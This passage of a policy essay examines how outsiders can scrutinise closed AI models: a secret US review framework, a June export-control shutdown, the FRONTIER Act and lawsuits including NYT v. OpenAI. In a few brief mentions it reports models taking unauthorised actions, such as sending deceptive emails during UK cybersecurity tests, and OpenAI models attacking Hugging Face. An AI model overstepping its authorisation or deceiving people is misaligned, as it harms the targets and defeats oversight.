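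The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its terms from people familiar with the process and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access, and even the company's own staff have limited use of them.

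That last condition is unusual, because most proposals for outside testing do little about a company's own use of unreleased models. But it applies only during the review, and staff may have been using the model for months by then.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan points out that this exempts the Chinese models that most worry US officials. The omission could also hurt American developers of open-weight models if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed.

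Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, because a published list of questions would help companies train their models to pass, and a description of what a model can do with a biological weapon might help somebody build one. These reasons do not apply to the rules on which models the government reviews, who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but argued that officials could use their early access to deny or restrict the public's access. They also warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

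In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without this information, the public cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or was never tested. The reviews may still make models safer, but a hospital cannot use them to choose between models.

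### The June withdrawal of two models

The government can also act without a company's consent. On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company shut off both models for everyone within hours.

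A letter from five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), gives this account and describes what followed. The government did not disclose its security concern at first, but later described it as a narrow jailbreak. After private negotiations, a group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

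Almost every model can be jailbroken to some extent, and outsiders could not tell why this case justified a shutdown. The danger may have been real. If officials had found a way to make Mythos 5 attack power stations, few people would have wanted them to wait for a hearing. The senators asked which legal powers the administration planned to use in future, how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability.

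The senators also asked about officials informally requesting changes to models while implying that export controls are the alternative. Such requests leave no order for a court to review. They also make the voluntary framework look less voluntary, since a company that declines a review knows the government can act against a model already on the market.

The letter warns that unpredictable shutdowns will push customers towards Chinese models. It cites the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the filters set by American models' owners blocked much of the work. Those filters are separate from export controls, but a customer deciding which model to depend on has to consider both.

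### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of this with published rules. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the broader discussion draft they released in June with the state laws. The bill went to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step as of September. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month. He hoped to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

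As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a Commerce Department official to oversee AI security and divide developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike in Illinois, a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, as would any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The Medicare breach would have been much more likely to qualify, although the bill does not define loss of control.

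The second tier covers developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents, which is broader access than in Illinois.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows its own rules. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first, and it would have to disclose any serious limits on its access. Safeguards would be good enough if they ensured that a model's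 expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is very hard to apply because nobody knows how to reliably quantify either the benefits or the risk.

A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This would give it a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too many. The company would still choose which organisation to hire.

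The bill's rules on redaction seem to conflict. One clause gives the government only a redacted copy of the yearly audit, but another requires a company to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Officials who see only the redacted copy cannot check whether the company has redacted too much.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day a company breaks the audit or reporting rules. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the company's own staff used it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what the company must do to have it lifted. The company could get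 a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

These rules would answer most of the senators' questions about the June withdrawal. According to the summary, they would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so an administration could try to use export controls again by citing another national security concern. Congress could close this gap by applying the same time limits and right to a hearing to any order that takes a model off the market.

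CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on 15 September. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

### Cost, leaks and capture

Complying with inspection laws is harder for smaller companies to afford, and the American laws mostly deal with this by exempting them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. The staff time needed to prepare documents and supervise visitors could cost more than the audit itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies reduce this time by appointing one person to deal with evaluators and by using standard terms instead of negotiating each time.

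Exempting companies by revenue is a problem because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would be exempt from the audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, however capable its model was. The EU bases its threshold on computing power, which is a better guide than revenue to what a model can do.

Inspections also increase the number of people who know an owner's secrets. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Sharing secrets with officials is also risky, and the Medicare breach showed that government systems are not always secure. Illinois reduces the risk by letting developers keep documents on their premises, and the EU could reduce it for models by testing them on the owner's servers.

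Testing can also cause harm directly. Nolan reports that during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. A law that requires more such tests should also require secure places to run them.

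The suspicion that AI companies are writing their own rules has some basis. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a "de facto" national standard. The FRONTIER Act would go further and stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the three state laws as examples of laws this clause targets.

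A company may support a federal law because it prefers one set of rules to fifty, so its support doesn't mean the rules are weak. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than any of the state laws, with broader access, a wider definition of incidents and far larger fines. The danger is that Congress will weaken the audits but keep the clause that overrides state laws, leaving companies with national rules weaker than the ones Illinois has already passed.

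The sponsors of the state laws don't think legislation will be enough by itself. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they urged AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for slowing development that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Illinois's timetable supports this expectation. Its first audits will begin about a year and a half after the governor signed the law, while Anthropic released Fable 5 and its successor within five months of each other.

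## Courts, product liability and access to evidence

A company can usually turn an evaluator away without penalty, but it can lose a lawsuit for withholding evidence that a court has ordered it to produce. Litigation therefore lets private individuals obtain evidence about a closed system even if the owner objects and no regulator is interested. They need a legal claim first, and they can see only evidence relevant to it.

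### From a claim to an inspection

In the United States, a lawsuit starts with a complaint. The judge dismisses it if the alleged facts, even if true, would not support a legal claim. If the case continues, it reaches discovery, where each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. The demands must be relevant to the dispute and proportionate to what is at stake.

Owners often object that the material is a trade secret, but this seldom prevents disclosure, because the judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and bars its use outside the lawsuit. The order might give access to the plaintiff's outside lawyers and experts but not to the plaintiff, who may be a competitor. For the most sensitive material, the experts may have to work under supervision on a computer that the owner controls. If the owner hides or destroys evidence, the judge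 can fine it or, in serious cases, tell the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt the owner's case.

### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. A federal court in Manhattan is handling the case with similar ones, 16 in all according to National Law Review (2026).

The newspapers first wanted to search OpenAI's training data for their articles. OpenAI let the newspapers' experts do this on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a company's servers. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the work saved on one machine, after the team had spent over 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the original folders and file names. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and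 OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Supervised inspection protects the owner's data, but here it also gave the owner control over the inspectors' results.

The newspapers also asked for ChatGPT's logs, to see how often it had reproduced their articles. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then agreed to 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. The newspapers wanted the whole sample, and in November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over.

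In its objection, OpenAI (2025) relied on the newspapers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. The rest might include letters to a partner or questions about immigration status, from people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI noted that the Times had itself claimed a reporter's privilege over some chat logs.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out his reasons. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order protected users sufficiently. He rejected OpenAI's comparison with a case about secretly recorded phone calls because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily typed their messages to a company that kept them lawfully. He also agreed with Wang that conversations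 containing none of the newspapers' text could matter, because they might support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Finally, he found that a judge did not have to choose the least intrusive way of obtaining evidence.

Stein was reviewing Wang's decision rather than deciding the matter afresh, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Another judge could therefore weigh privacy differently. The best argument for the order is that OpenAI would have found only the logs that matched its own search terms, and the newspapers could not have checked what it missed. The order still intruded on the privacy of users, who had no say in it.

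Few outside testers have had such a large sample of what people actually ask a closed model. The size matters because relevant conversations are so rare. At the lower end of the newspapers' estimate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have had only about a one in ten chance of containing even one.

Discovery can also recover evidence about how a system used to behave. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million more logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Querying ChatGPT today could not show how it behaved before the filter.

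Like embedded evaluators, however, plaintiffs may not know what to ask for. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises their accusation that OpenAI deleted logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports their claim that an employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements. These are an opponent's allegations, but the plaintiffs were able to question an employee under oath, which an invited evaluator has no power to do.

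Some of the evidence has become public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a message in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". The logs remain under the protective order.

### The right to contest a decision

People have also gone to court because a secret program influenced a decision about them. Three American cases depended on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

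In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a prison sentence that a Wisconsin judge had imposed after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The program's owner would not reveal how COMPAS weighed his answers. The state's supreme court held that using the score did not violate due process, because Loomis could check the information used to calculate it and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court said a score must not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

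*Houston Federation of Teachers v. HISD* (2017) concerned a school district that could dismiss teachers for low scores. A private company's software produced the scores by estimating each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. A federal judge held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. He did not order the company to reveal its formula. He suggested that the remedy would be to stop using the scores for dismissals, which would leave the trade secret intact. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

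In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that a murder defendant was entitled to the source code and related documents for TrueAllele, a program that matches people to mixed samples of DNA. Prosecutors had relied on the program, and its owner had offered to let the defence inspect the code only on very strict terms. The court ordered disclosure under a protective order so that the defendant's expert could test the program's reliability before the trial judge decided whether to admit the evidence.

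The European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the company that ran the check must explain which of the customer's data it used and how, clearly enough for her to understand and challenge the result (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If the company claims that this would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. A country cannot exempt trade secrets from the right altogether.

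### Code and usable explanations

The defendant in *Pickett* needed the code to show that the program might contain mistakes. An expert can read code that a programmer wrote, compare it with the method the owner describes and look for errors. The Austrian customer needed an explanation of her result. The Court of Justice said that giving her an algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. She probably could not use a thousand lines of code, but she could use a statement that one unpaid bill had changed the decision.

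Seeing the code might not have satisfied Loomis either. According to Grozdanovski (2024), Loomis wanted to know why people relied on the program's output. The judge could have given some of those reasons without help from the program's owner.

The gap between code and explanation is wider with a language model. The code that runs the model contains little about how to treat a patient's notes, and nobody can read the weights like a program. The closest equivalent to the order in *Pickett* would be permission to run the same version of the model many times on the disputed input, with its instructions and filters in place. An expert could alter one fact at a time to find out what changed the answer. Asking the model why it answered as it did would be much less reliable, because it can give a plausible reason that played no part in the answer.

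The European right is also limited to decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect somebody. A patient whose doctor reads an AI-generated summary and then chooses the treatment would probably not qualify.

### Chatbots as products

If a model is legally a product, its owner may owe people a safe design and adequate warnings. In many US states, a company is strictly liable for a defective product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. A plaintiff can often prove a design defect by showing that a safer design was feasible. That makes the company's internal tests, rejected safeguards and complaints relevant, and so open to discovery.

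Megan Garcia brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so could not be a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

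That distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for a model's tendency to agree with a suicidal user, because the tendency comes from training but causes harm only through words. No court resolved this question in Garcia's case, which Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

A San Francisco court now coordinates twelve suits claiming that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of them. Five concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. Coordination lets one judge settle disputes over evidence once, which saves the families money.

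Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at a university. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for criminals' use of factual information. The second argument may be stronger, since a library would not be liable for lending the shooter a book, but it would be weaker if the records showed that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

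State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines 13 complaints from two days in October, eight of them filed by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded statements about safety, particularly to parents. Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. To win a deception claim, a state may need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made those statements.

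### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles by statute much of what American courts are still debating. It expressly treats software as a product, including, according to its preamble, AI systems and software used through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

A maker remains responsible for faults that its own updates introduce, and no contract can remove its liability to an injured person. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so it would not help a job applicant unfairly rejected by a model.

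Because of the new rules' start date, a model launched in Europe in November, such as Claude Fable 5.2, appears to stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new rules could still apply if the owner substantially modifies the model later or another company builds it into a new product.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents or hearings. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the preamble, this can include compiling new documents from existing records, which could be far more useful to a patient than raw logs.

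### A patient who cannot see inside the model

Suppose that in 2027 a European hospital buys a tool that uses a closed model to summarise patient notes. One patient's notes record that she takes 10 milligrams of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, but the tool's summary lists the dose as daily. A doctor relies on the summary, and the overdose damages the patient's bone marrow.

She can sue the company that made the tool, and the model's owner as the maker of a defective component. If either company is based outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The doctor's failure to check the notes does not reduce what these companies owe her, although they may be able to recover part of the money from others.

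Her notes, the summary, the prescription and her blood tests should make the claim plausible. She then asks for the record of that request, including the model version and any action by the filters. She also asks for earlier complaints and the companies' tests for dosing errors. She does not ask for the weights, because they would tell her very little and disclosing them would expose the owner's most valuable secret. If the companies object, the judge can restrict access to the records to her lawyer and an independent expert.

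She must normally prove that the product was defective, but the court will presume this in any of the following situations.

| Situation | What it could mean in her case |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The owner refuses to produce its tests for dosing errors |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | The tool keeps no logs, although the law requires them |
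| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The summary contradicts the notes it was meant to summarise |
| Proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | Her expert gets the same error repeatedly but cannot explain it |

The last situation matters most for closed models. The European Union cites having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty. The patient would only have to show that a defect was likely. If she established a defect, the court would also presume that it caused the overdose, because a wrong dose typically causes that kind of harm.

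The companies can rebut each presumption. The tool's maker might show that the hospital's records already contained the mistake, while the model's owner might blame the maker's instructions to the model. To do so, they would have to produce their own evidence, so they could lose the case if they keep it secret.

The owner's best argument may be that the summary is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The patient would answer that her complaint is about the software, whose purpose is to summarise notes correctly. Her argument seems better, but no court has tested it.

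The judge would also have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect such a tool to be. Even a good model sometimes makes mistakes, and the directive specifies no acceptable error rate. If the patient won because the companies failed to rebut a presumption, she would be compensated without anyone learning why the model wrote "daily".

### Delay, cost and private outcomes

Most lawsuits come after somebody has suffered harm, and they are slow. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions in November 2026, almost three years after the Times sued. A model's owner may have retired it by the time a court orders a test.

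The cost of litigation rules out many claims. The Times told investors that it spent $10.8 million on litigation over generative AI in 2024 alone. In a 2022 proposal for a separate AI liability law, reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission warned that very high initial costs could deter victims from claiming at all. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal. The new directive's presumptions should reduce the need for expensive experts, but a lawsuit over a minor injury may still cost a patient more than she could win.

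What the parties learn may also stay private. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. Settlements prevent a trial at which such evidence might become public. A family may reasonably prefer money now to years in court, but other parents then learn nothing from the case. Judges can help by unsealing records that no longer need protection, as in the Times case. The EU will publish final judgments from member states' appeal courts in a free database, but the database will not include settlements or the evidence behind them.

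Contracts can keep a dispute out of court. OpenAI's terms for US consumers have included an arbitration clause since 2023, which sends most disputes to a private decision-maker and usually allows much less discovery than a court would. The clause does not automatically protect other companies. Microsoft, for example, failed to force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A patient who never agreed to the model owner's terms would also have a good argument that they do not bind her.

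Courts can sometimes act before further harm occurs. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a California order that made OpenAI keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he was using ChatGPT to harass her. She could point to a specific danger from one person, but suing over what a future model might do is much harder because US federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that groups in California are nevertheless asking a court to halt the development of new models, which they say endanger public health and computer systems. If the judge lets the case reach discovery, the groups could seek internal safety records before a disaster occurs.
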